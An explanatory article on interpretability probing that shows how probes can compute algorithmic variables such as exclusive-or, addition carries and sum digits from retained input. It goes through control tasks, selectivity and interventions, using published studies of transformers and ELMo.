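# Probes that compute an algorithmic variable instead of reading it

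## What a probe measures, and how it can compute the answer itself

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a chosen variable from a neural network's internal activity, while the network stays fixed. Researchers have used probes to look for grammar, hidden backdoors, and algorithmic variables, which are intermediate values in a known step-by-step procedure, such as the carry in a sum or the colour of a square on a game board. A high score shows that the network's activity contains enough information to determine the variable, but not whether the network or the probe computed it. If the probe scores well on a variable that the network never computed, the result is a false positive.

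### How researchers train and test a probe

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, applies simple nonlinear functions and outputs a new list. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one such list for each token at every layer. This list is called the hidden state, written h in the formulas below.

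The simplest probe is linear. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

softmax(Ah + b)

where A is a table of weights, b a list of offsets, and softmax a function that turns scores into probabilities. Each score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so for a yes-or-no variable the probe can only draw one flat boundary through the space of hidden states. An MLP probe (for "multilayer perceptron") has a hidden layer of its own:

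softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This lets the probe compute nonlinear functions, and with more hidden units, it can compute more of them.

To train either kind, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the hidden states, pair each with the correct value of the variable and adjust the probe's weights until its errors are small. They then score it on examples it has not seen. In a typical recent case, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses linear probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will correct the answer when pasted into a run without such reasoning. The questions fall into five groups, and a probe trained on four is scored on the fifth, because similar hidden states from the same chain of reasoning would otherwise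 appear in both the training and test sets. In one model, only 17% of the states correct the answer, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right 83% of the time. The paper therefore reports how well the probe ranks successes above failures instead of its accuracy.

Researchers look for algorithmic variables because correct answers alone are little evidence of how a network reached them. A network that adds numbers correctly may follow a procedure, or it may have memorized many question-answer pairs. If it works in steps, the intermediate values should appear in its hidden states before the answer does. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies this reasoning to a task in which each input updates a running state, and trains probes for the current state, the next state and the final answer. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the same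 kind of measurement, namely that the reasoning is complete at a layer if a probe there accurately predicts the final answer. A very small example shows how that inference can fail.

### The exclusive-or example

In a simple example, the input is two bits, x₁ and x₂, with all four combinations equally common. The variable of interest is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The layer under study only copies its input, without computing the exclusive-or, so h = (x₁, x₂).

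A linear probe predicts 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. To be right on all four inputs it would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for the two mixed cases, and b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 for the two matching ones. Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. Both cannot hold, so the probe must miss at least one input in four, and 75% is its ceiling. (The usual training loss does not even lead there. It is lowest when both weights are zero and the probe gives every input a probability of one half.)

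An MLP probe needs only two hidden units to get everything right, using ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1):

| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Probe output | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Fresh test data will not expose the problem, because the probe has learned a correct general rule and will score 100% on any number of new examples. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns of the same problem at full scale, where large probes can fit mappings that the language model does not implement.

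Linear probes are safer than nonlinear ones, but they can still compute the answer themselves. Suppose the layer holds the bits x₁ and x₂ and also their product x₁x₂, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. The exclusive-or equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, a weighted sum of these three entries, so a linear probe scores 100% even if no part of the network has computed that sum. Something similar may happen in real models. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post from January 2024, reported that linear probes could read the exclusive-or of unrelated features from large language models, even where the models had no obvious reason to compute it. One explanation discussed in the post is that these combinations become readable "by accident", as a by-product of other useful computation.

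### Why a retained input is enough

The two-bit layer is one case of a general pattern. An algorithmic variable v is a function of the input, v = f(x), and so is the hidden state, h = E(x). If no two inputs share a hidden state, E has an inverse, and v = f(E⁻¹(h)). Any probe flexible enough to approximate this combined function can predict v, whatever the layer was doing. Hewitt and Liang state that if the encoding loses no information, a flexible enough probe could learn any task from it, given enough examples.

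Information theory gives the same point a precise form. The mutual information I(V; X) is the amount of uncertainty about V that knowledge of X removes, measured in bits. The data-processing inequality holds that processing can lose information about V but never add any. For a hidden state h computed from the input X alone,

I(V; h) ≤ I(V; X)

with equality whenever X is recoverable from h. In the two-bit example both sides equal one bit. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, a language model from 2018, and concluded that its hidden states hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. They also concluded that researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train, since in terms of information there is no difference between finding a structure and learning the task.

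That advice is sound for measuring information. It does not help determine whether a network carried out a step, because no layer can increase the amount of information, even when it does useful work. A layer can, however, change the form of the information so that a simple operation can extract what previously took several. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and urge researchers to define it more rigorously. They add that it is certainly not just a matter of counting a probe's layers.

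In principle, the layers of a real language model keep all of the input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different texts produce different hidden states at the last token of a standard transformer language model, with probability one over the random starting weights. The proof covers untrained networks as well as trained ones. They also compared the hidden states of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without error.

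Distinct hidden states can still be hard to read. The recovery algorithm works through the text one token at a time, running the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded hidden state, and it needs the hidden states at every position. An ordinary probe doesn't run this search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states explicitly that recovery has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. The theorem guarantees that a function from hidden state to variable exists, but not that a probe of a given size will find it.

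Measurements with restricted decoders give more mixed results. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) studied nine image-recognition networks, fitting a linear decoder at each layer to rebuild small patches of the layer's input from its output. In seven of the networks, the share of variance the decoder could recover fell from about 100% at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last, counting only layers whose filters span more than one position. Layers that did not reduce the dimension of their input stayed near 100% at any depth. Larger decoders recovered more wherever there was a real bottleneck, so the figures are lower bounds. Random weights did better than trained ones in some architectures and worse in others, which suggests that much of what a layer keeps depends on its shape rather than on what it has learned.

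Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, show how a retained input can mislead. Earlier work had trained small networks to estimate a quantity from two noisy signals, and had concluded that the networks represent the correct probability distribution over that quantity. Kalburge and Lengyel built a "copycat" network whose hidden layer only copies the signals, and it did equally well on the earlier test. They call the mistaken inference the readout fallacy, and they add a second probe that tries to reconstruct the raw input. A layer meets their strict standard only if the distribution can be decoded and the input cannot. The trained networks failed because, for the most part, they had compressed their inputs no more than the copycat had.

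The strict standard is hard to meet. A network can compute a carry and still keep both digits, and the injectivity theorem suggests that a transformer's design nearly guarantees it will fail the test against a strong enough probe. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore also apply a weaker standard, which allows the input to remain as long as a linear probe can read the distribution. On a harder task, estimating the sum of two quantities, training did not significantly change the gap between linear and MLP probes.

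### Three explanations of a high score

The two-bit task can produce a high score in three ways.

The network may have computed the exclusive-or, in which case some entry or direction in its hidden state carries that value, and the probe only has to read it.

The probe may have computed the variable from input information retained in the hidden state, as the MLP probe did above. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes such a variable as computable from the hidden state but not meaningfully encoded in it.

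A probe can also score well because a simpler feature of the input correlates with the variable. Suppose x₂ is 1 in only one example out of ten. The exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂ then equals x₁ in the other nine, so a linear probe that reads only x₁ scores 90%, even if neither the model nor the probe computes the exclusive-or. Real algorithmic variables also correlate with simpler features. For example, when two random digits are added, knowing one of them is enough to guess the carry correctly 75% of the time.

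More than one of these explanations can be true at once. In the stored-product example, the network did part of the computation and the linear probe did the rest, and a single score cannot show how much each did.

A network may compute a variable without using it to produce its output. *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of lecture slides by Potts, gives a small example. A network takes three numbers x, y and z. Its hidden layer holds x + y, x + y + z and z, and its output copies x + y + z. A probe finds x + y in the hidden layer, where the network did compute it, but deleting that value would not change the output.

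Trained networks show the same gap. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. In the simplest network, an MLP probe recovered tense with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the training data had mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors used as input. When they used random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on the full training set fell from 83.7% to 60.1%, where guessing gives 50%.

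Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, examined a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising two internal states. Linear probes on one of these states predicted whether a Sudoku cell violated the row rule with 88.3% accuracy, and whether a maze solution contained a valid path with 95.7% accuracy. Rodrigues and Kang then removed the directions that the probes relied on. Performance barely changed, and removing random directions had a similar effect. But wiping the whole state at every step cut Sudoku cell accuracy by 19.3%, so the network depends on the state, though apparently not on those directions. This doesn't prove that the network ignores the variables, since a network may hold redundant copies of the same information, as Barez and colleagues point out.

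### The guards

Researchers have developed several guards against reading too much into a probe's score:

- A control task keeps the inputs and the set of labels but assigns the labels at random, so that only the probe can learn it.
- Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.
- An input-only baseline is the score of a probe trained on the network's input, or on a stated part of it, instead of on hidden states.
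- An untrained-network baseline is the score that a probe reaches on the same architecture with random weights.
- A layer comparison trains the same kind of probe at every layer and looks for the depth at which accuracy rises or falls.
- An intervention changes a hidden state and checks whether the network's output changes as the supposed variable predicts.

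## Carries and sum digits in addition

Column addition is a good case for testing these guards because every intermediate value follows from the input by a short rule. We can therefore calculate how well a probe could score using only the digits, before looking inside any network. These scores are very high, even for linear probes.

### What the digits alone give away

Suppose two numbers, a and b, have digits drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 9. Their units digits are a₀ and b₀, their tens digits are a₁ and b₁, and so on.

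The units column produces a carry when a₀ + b₀ is at least 10. If a₀ is 0, no value of b₀ does this. If a₀ is 1, only b₀ = 9 does, and in general a₀ of the ten possible values do. Adding 0 + 1 + … + 9 gives 45 carrying pairs out of 100, so a probe that always answered "no carry" would be right 55% of the time. A linear probe on the raw digits only has to check whether

a₀ + b₀ > 9.5

This is a weighted sum compared with a threshold, so the probe scores 100%.

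Later carries look harder, because a carry can ripple through several columns. But the carry out of the tens column is 1 exactly when the last two digits of each number, read as two-digit numbers, add up to 100 or more:

10(a₁ + b₁) + (a₀ + b₀) > 99.5

For 58 + 47, the left side is 10 × 9 + 15 = 105, so there is a carry even though the tens digits add up to only 9. For the hundreds column, the weights are 100, 10 and 1, and the threshold is 999.5. Every carry is a linear threshold of this kind, so a linear probe with access to the digits up to that column can compute it correctly, even when it depends on carries from lower columns.

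Far less information is enough for a high score. Suppose the probe has access only to the tens digits, and predicts a carry out of that column whenever a₁ + b₁ is 10 or more:

| a₁ + b₁ | Share of all problems | Does the column carry? | Problems the probe gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 45% | Never | 45% |
| 9 | 10% | Only if the units column carries (45% of the time) | 5.5% |
| 10 to 18 | 45% | Always | 45% |

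The total is 95.5%. The column has no carry in 45% + 5.5% = 50.5% of problems, so a probe that always predicted "no carry" would score 50.5%. A linear probe could therefore improve on that baseline by 45 percentage points if the hidden state had kept the two digits, even if the network had computed nothing from them.

A language model looks up a separate list of numbers for each token, so it does not receive digits as quantities. This makes little difference, because ten lists of several hundred random numbers are almost certain to be linearly independent, and a weighted sum can then convert them back into the values 0 to 9.

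The units digit of the sum is harder for a linear probe, because it wraps around: a₀ + b₀ = 3 and a₀ + b₀ = 13 both give a 3. All ten digits are equally common, so guessing scores 10%. A linear probe gives each possible digit a score and picks the highest. Let s = a₀ + b₀, and give each digit the score

2ms − m²

where m is a sum that ends in that digit. This equals s² − (s − m)², so the digit whose m lies closest to s wins. Now let m be 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 for the digits 4 to 9, and 10, 11, 12 and 13 for the digits 0 to 3. The probe is then right whenever s lies between 4 and 13. The numbers of digit pairs with those sums are 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, which add up to 75. A linear probe can therefore reach 75% on the units digit.

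A linear probe can get the last digit of the sum right for at most 75 of the 100 digit pairs, however the network encodes the digits, as long as the hidden state keeps the two digits separate. The limit again comes from exclusive-or, as the problems 2 + 3, 7 + 3, 2 + 8 and 7 + 8 show. The answer ends in 0 when exactly one of the digits 2 and 3 has been raised by 5, and in 5 otherwise, so a linear probe must miss at least one of the four problems. All 100 digit pairs divide into 25 such groups, made by adding 5 to either digit, to both or to neither.

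An MLP probe has no such limit. The carry equals ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10), and the units digit equals s minus ten times the carry, so three hidden units are enough for 100% accuracy. The tens digit takes five. The probe may not need to find this rule, because there are only 100 pairs of units digits. With 4,000 training problems, each pair appears about 40 times, and an ordinary random split puts practically every pair in both the training and test sets. An MLP probe with enough hidden units can therefore memorize the answer for every pair and score 100% on problems it hasn't seen. Holding out some pairs from training would reveal this memorization, but a probe that had learned the rule would still pass.

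Restricting the probe to a linear one is therefore no safeguard for carries. Selectivity would not reveal this problem either, because a linear probe fits random labels for digit pairs badly and so looks selective even while it computes the carry. The restriction does help for sum digits, because a linear probe that scores well above 75% on the units digit must be using some nonlinear combination of the two digits that the network has formed. That combination may still be a by-product, like the stored product x₁x₂ in the exclusive-or example.

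### What a rise or a fall across layers can mean

Comparing probe accuracy across layers seems to show whether the probe or the network computes the variable. A probe that computes it from retained input should be accurate from the first layer, since the input is already available there. Accuracy should instead stay low up to some depth and then rise if the network does the computing.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) contains examples of both patterns. It studies transformers trained to find one digit of N in base B. The textbook solution is to compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder on division by B. Linear probes recovered Bᴰ perfectly at layer 0, so that score is not evidence that later layers had computed it. Probe accuracy for the answer peaked at layer 9, at 89.1%.

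The argument assumes that the input is equally available at every layer, which is false for most positions in a transformer. Researchers who study addition usually probe the "=" sign or the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer. When that token enters the network, its hidden state is the same for every problem, so a carry probe scores at chance. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, then copies information about the two numbers into that hidden state. As soon as the digits arrive, a linear probe can apply its threshold, and its accuracy rises from about 50% to 100% even though the network has only moved the digits.

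Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found a curve of this shape in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model from 2024. Yan used linear probes on the last prompt token to detect a carry in the units, tens or hundreds column of three-digit sums. Accuracy began to climb around layer 14 and was close to 100% for all three columns by layer 19. Yan interprets the order in which different variables become readable as support for a "computation-like" process over memorization, but acknowledges that the probes are correlational and do not show that the model uses what they find. The carry experiment compared accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing, but if the three-digit numbers were already readable at the last token, a probe could reach 100% by computing the carry from them.

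Independent evidence suggests that copying happens at about this depth. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) limited the layers in which tokens could exchange information during mental arithmetic. Accuracy stayed high on a wide variety of tasks when the last token received information from the other tokens in only a few middle layers and did the meaningful computation itself, very late in the network. If Llama-3 works the same way, copying alone would make a carry curve rise in the middle layers.

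Once the digits of the two numbers being added are linearly readable at a position, the carry is too, because it is a threshold on their weighted sum. This is true whether or not the network ever computes a carry. So it doesn't help to train linear probes for the digits at the same position and check whether the carry becomes readable later than they do.

Sum digits are more useful here because of the 75% ceiling, as Yan's other probes show. At layer 19, linear probes could pick out the exact sum from ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, with nearly 100% accuracy. But the sum is a weighted sum of the digits of the two numbers, so a linear probe can do the adding itself. Probes could read the separate digits of the sum with high, stable accuracy only after about layer 28, where Yan describes the decoding as near-perfect. For the units and tens digits, this is far above what a linear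 probe could get from copied digits, so by then the network had combined the two numbers nonlinearly. This order fits a simple account in which the numbers arrive in the middle layers and the network works out the answer afterwards. The account does not need a separate stage for computing carries.

A drop in probe accuracy is ambiguous too. In Yan's experiment, accuracy for the hundreds carry peaked around layer 19 or 20, dropped noticeably and then recovered slightly. Yan suggests that later processing partly obscures a carry that the model no longer needs. But if the probe had been computing the carry from copied digits, accuracy would also drop when the network overwrote those digits.

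Probing the parts of a layer separately does not remove the difficulty. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, add three 10-digit numbers, so that the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2. At the final layer a linear probe identified the incoming carry with 96.84% accuracy on balanced data. They define the carry as the whole-number part of

r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

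where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. This is the same weighted sum as before, now with two thresholds, at 1 and 2, and linear scores can separate the three cases perfectly. When Wen and colleagues probed the outputs of the attention blocks and the feed-forward blocks separately, layer by layer, the sharpest gains in carry accuracy came in the attention outputs. The feed-forward outputs mostly followed. They suggest that attention consolidates the carry first. Attention is also the only part of the network that can bring in digits from other tokens, though, so copying predicts the same pattern.

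### Small transformers and the digits they do not need yet

Low probe scores can be more informative than high ones. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers from scratch, each with four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, to add numbers with sums of up to 999. Each model read the numbers either as single tokens or digit by digit, and wrote its answer in either format, which made four kinds of model. The digits were ordered from units to hundreds, so a model that writes its answer digit by digit never needs a later digit to produce the current one.

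Baeumel and colleagues expected a model that outputs the sum digit by digit, units first, to have computed only the units digit at the "=" sign, since it needs only that digit next. A model that outputs the whole number as one token must have computed all three digits by then. To test this, they trained probes for each digit of the sum at "=" after each layer, using 5,000 problems split 80/20. The linear probe results largely matched the prediction. In the models with digit-by-digit output, the probes could read the units digit, but their accuracy on the tens and hundreds digits stayed near chance (10%). In the models with whole-number output, all three digits became readable by the last layer, although the units digit was only partly readable in the models that also took whole numbers as input.

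The near-chance scores are stronger evidence here than in most probing studies, because a linear probe could have computed the hundreds digit itself. No sum exceeds 999, so the hundreds digit depends only on which interval of 100 the sum falls into, and a linear probe can identify that interval from the digits of the two numbers. If those digits had been linearly readable at "=", the hundreds probe would have scored far above chance. Its failure therefore suggests that the network had neither computed the hundreds digit nor kept the digits needed to compute it. Baeumel and colleagues conclude only that the later digits are not accessible to the probe, which leaves open the possibility that they are present.

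Baeumel and colleagues also trained MLP probes with 64 hidden units, more than ten times the number needed to compute a tens digit. The results were broadly the same, except in the models that took whole numbers as input and gave digits as output. In those models, the MLP probe read the tens and hundreds digits with above-chance accuracy at layers 1 and 2, counting from 0. The signal did not last into layer 3, the final layer, and the linear probe did not find it. They attribute the signal to the capacity of the MLP probe, which they think was partly solving the addition itself.

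The models' input format gives good reason to believe these results. When the input arrives digit by digit, attention can fetch only the units digits. When each number is a single token, one vector represents all three of its digits, and attention may have to bring the whole vector to "=" before later layers can isolate the units digit. Among the models that output digit by digit, the signal appeared only in those that took each number as a single token. At the last layer, a linear probe still read the hundreds digit with 18% accuracy in these models, compared with 10% in those that took digits as input.

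The two arguments that Baeumel and colleagues give are weaker. One is that the signal disappears by layer 3. But that would happen whether the probe was reading digits that the network computed and later discarded, or computing them from input that the network later discarded. The other is that the linear probe failed, which would also happen if the network had computed the digits and stored them in a nonlinear form. They suggest this themselves for a different model. In the models with whole numbers on both sides, the MLP probe predicted the units digit much better than the linear probe did, and they take the gap as a sign of a possibly nonlinear representation. The gap alone could also mean that the MLP probe was computing the digit itself, but the model's behaviour supports their interpretation, since it gets the units digit right 85.7% of the time and so must have that information somewhere.

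Training might also have led the network to compute the later digits early. Although training does not directly reward the hidden state at "=" for containing the tens digit, the model can attend to "=" when it later writes that digit, and the training signal for the digit flows back along the same path. Later tokens could use a tens digit computed at layer 1 or 2, but not one that appeared only in the output of layer 3, because no further layer remains to read it. Early computation would therefore produce the pattern that the MLP probe found, in which the signal is present in the middle layers and gone by the end.

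The most useful test would be an input-only baseline, with the same 64-unit probe trained on the same problems but given the token embeddings of the two numbers instead of the hidden state at "=". If this baseline matched the scores at layers 1 and 2, the probe's own ability to add would be enough to explain them, whereas a much lower score would mean that the network had done part of the addition. Researchers could also check whether the tens and hundreds digits of the two input numbers are readable at "=" in layers 1 and 2 but not in layer 3, because the capacity explanation requires the input digits to be present in the layers where the signal appears. To test for early preparation, they could block later tokens from attending to "=" and see whether the tens and hundreds digits of the answer become less accurate.

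A second experiment reversed the order of the digits. With the hundreds digit first, a model must know whether a carry is coming before it writes anything, so information about the lower columns has to reach "=". Linear probes at the last layer did read the later digits better:

| Model | Second digit, units first | Second digit, hundreds first | Third digit, units first | Third digit, hundreds first |
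|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in, digits out | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers in, digits out | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models partly resolve later digits when the task forces them to look ahead, but the probe scores do not show this. Finding the carry only requires the lower digits of the two numbers to be present, and from those a linear probe can compute up to about 75% of the tens and units digits of the sum. The highest score in the hundreds-first columns is 69%, so the probe could have computed these digits itself. The models must still have resolved the carry, because those with digit-by-digit output got nearly every problem right.

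### Carry probes in Olmo-3

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carries in a much larger model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Dalton probed the version after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and the final version, after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Both versions added numbers of two, four and six digits and wrote out their reasoning. At three places in the text, linear probes at each of the 32 layers predicted the carry into a column, the carry out of it and the column's digit in the sum.

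The table gives accuracy averaged over layers and columns, next to the score for always choosing the commonest answer:

| Variable | Position | Commonest answer | Fine-tuned version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming carry | End of the prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Incoming carry | Two-thirds through the reasoning | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Incoming carry | Digits of the answer | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |
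| Outgoing carry | End of the prompt | 54.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Outgoing carry | Two-thirds through the reasoning | 54.8% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| Outgoing carry | Digits of the answer | 54.8% | 74.9% | 72.2% |
| Sum digit | End of the prompt | 25.2% | 22.8% | 22.7% |
| Sum digit | Two-thirds through the reasoning | 25.2% | 19.4% | 20.6% |

Accuracy varied little with depth. For the outgoing carry at the end of the prompt, the fine-tuned version's scores ranged from 69.0% at the worst layer to 76.6% at the best, and no layer stands out as the place where the model computes the carry. Accuracy that is flat from the earliest layers is usually taken as evidence that the probe computes the carry itself or uses a simple cue available at every layer.

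Dalton concludes that carry information is decodable, which is true in the sense that the probes beat the commonest answer. That is also the only baseline in the appendix on probing (Appendix E), which has no control task and no input-only baseline. The missing comparison matters, because these scores are low by the standard of the raw digits. With uniform digits, a linear probe with access to both digits of a column would get the outgoing carry right at least 95% of the time. With only one of the two digits it would still get about 75%. The best averages in the table are close to that second figure, so a hidden state that contained one digit per column, and no carry, could account for them. (Dalton balanced the problems by number of carries, so the figures for uniform digits are only a rough guide.)

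At the answer tokens, the sum digit gives the carry probes another cue. Dalton left out the sum-digit probes there because the token already contains the digit, but kept the carry probes because the digit is not itself their label. The digit still strongly hints at the carry. A column with a sum digit of 0 has usually added up to 10 and produced a carry, while a column with a 9 usually has not carried. With uniform digits, guessing the outgoing carry from the column's sum digit alone is right 75% of the time, very close to the 74.9% and 72.2% in the table. This match is only limited evidence that the probes use the cue, because Dalton trained each column's probe on all the answer tokens together, and only some of them contain that column's digit.

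The probes may also have had too little data. Dalton dropped problems on which the model never finished its reasoning, which left 192 training problems for the fine-tuned version and 125 for the final one. Each hidden state has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can fit so few examples almost perfectly without finding anything that generalizes. This would help explain why the sum-digit probes did worse than always giving the most common digit. It also means the low scores here, unlike those of Baeumel and colleagues, are weak evidence of what the hidden states contain. Training the same probe on the digits of the same problems would show how much of the shortfall is due to the small sample.

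Dalton went further than most probing studies and tried to control the carry. A successful intervention would make the model continue as if the carry into one column had been 1 instead of 0, or the reverse. The test problems were built so that this should change only one digit of the answer. For instance, if a column contains 3 + 4, its digit should change from 7 to 8, with no carry out in either case.

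Dalton first tried moving the hidden state along the carry probe's learned direction, as far as the average position for the opposite carry, one token and one layer at a time. On 73 problems, this had no detectable effect on the model's preference for the altered answer, compared with equally large moves in random directions.

The second attempt used distributed alignment search to look for a better direction. This method learns a rotation of the hidden state and a block of the rotated entries such that swapping the block between two problems should swap the carry. Dalton trained it on 1,024 pairs of problems and tested it on 64 others. The swap produced the predicted answer in one test pair (1.6%) for the fine-tuned version and eight (12.5%) for the final version, even though the block took up about half of the hidden state.

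In the third attempt, Dalton skipped the learning step and copied whole hidden states from one problem into another at the eight tokens just before the model worked on the column. This never produced the complete predicted answer in 64 test pairs.

Successful interventions would have been strong evidence that the model represents and uses carries, but their failure is harder to interpret, as Dalton acknowledges. The carry may be spread over more tokens or layers than the interventions covered, it may be stored nonlinearly, or the model may not add column by column in the way the test assumes.

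The model may also take the carry from its own written reasoning, where a line such as "write down 2, carry 1" remains available to every later token. Some of Dalton's other results suggest this. Dalton blocked attention to the text that works out a carry and the text that applies it. The fine-tuned version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 57.1%, while blocking random pairs of statements lowered it only to 89.3%. The final version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% for random pairs. Blocking the carry statements also disturbed other digits of the answer, so the loss of the carry may not explain the whole drop. But if the models do read the carry from the text, changing a few hidden states would leave the written carry in place for later layers to read again.

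## Part-of-speech tags and random labels: control tasks and selectivity

For addition problems, simple arithmetic gives the score that a probe could reach from the digits alone. We can't calculate this for part-of-speech tagging, because nobody has a short formula that turns a sentence into the grammatical category of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore measured the probe's own ability directly by training it on random labels. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers instead of a transformer's attention. ELMo is now only of historical interest, but researchers still use the method, often to argue that a network encodes the variable they probed for.

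### How a control task works

Part-of-speech tagging labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical annotations, uses 45 tags. The probe receives the hidden state of one word and predicts its tag. A word's tag can depend on context, since "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others.

For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew one tag at random for each word type (each distinct word). They drew common tags more often to keep the overall tag frequencies similar to the real ones. Every occurrence of a word then has the same tag, so if "dog" is assigned "adverb", it is labeled an adverb throughout the training and test text.

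Each word must keep the same random tag everywhere it occurs. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat guessing on new sentences. With one tag per word, a probe can do well on new sentences by identifying the word from its hidden state and outputting the tag it learned for that word. Ordinary test data doesn't expose this memorization, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. The network wasn't trained on the random tags, so Hewitt and Liang attribute the score on them to the probe alone. They recommend probes with both high accuracy on the real tags and high selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

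They also built a control task for predicting dependency edges, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked". The correct output is a position in the sentence rather than a tag, so they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. They used a bilinear probe instead of a linear one. It scores a pair of hidden states by multiplying their entries together and adding up the weighted products.

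### Similar accuracy, very different selectivity

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on ELMo's first recurrent layer, using 39,832 sentences. With the default settings, which gave each hidden layer of an MLP probe 1,000 units, they obtained these accuracies (in percent):

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real edges | Random edges | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for edges) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
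| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear probe and the smaller MLP differ in accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by more than 21 on random tags. A probe that can learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word could also store each word's usual tag, so the MLP's 97.3% on real tags is poor evidence about ELMo. The linear probe memorizes less, though its 71.2% on random tags shows that it still memorizes a lot.

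On dependency edges, the MLP with one hidden layer learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the real grammar, but it beat the bilinear probe by 3.3 points on the real edges. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that a bilinear function cannot extract all the information about sentence structure in ELMo's representations, and they accept that using an MLP is sometimes justified despite its lower selectivity.

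### Limiting the probe

Hewitt and Liang then tried five ways of restraining their probes. Shrinking the hidden layers worked well for tags. Reducing the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy on random tags from 92.8% to 80.6% but its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points, so its selectivity rose to 16.6. Giving the linear probe a similar bottleneck of 10 numbers raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0. These two restricted probes have the same number of weights (10,690, leaving out the offsets) and differ only in the ReLU between the MLP's two steps. The ReLU raises accuracy on random tags by 16.6 points, so the number of weights doesn't reliably indicate how much a probe can memorize.

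Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also made the tagging probes more selective, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary tags. For dependency edges, however, it reduced accuracy on the real task too much. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, worked better for edges. It raised the smaller MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 1.8 points. Stopping training early made little difference for tags but helped the MLP probes somewhat on edges.

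Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help MLP probes. At a rate of 40%, it lowered their selectivity on tags from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two, though it did help the linear and bilinear probes. Dropout is meant to close the gap between training and test accuracy. A memorized list of words and tags also works on new sentences, so it leaves hardly any gap to close.

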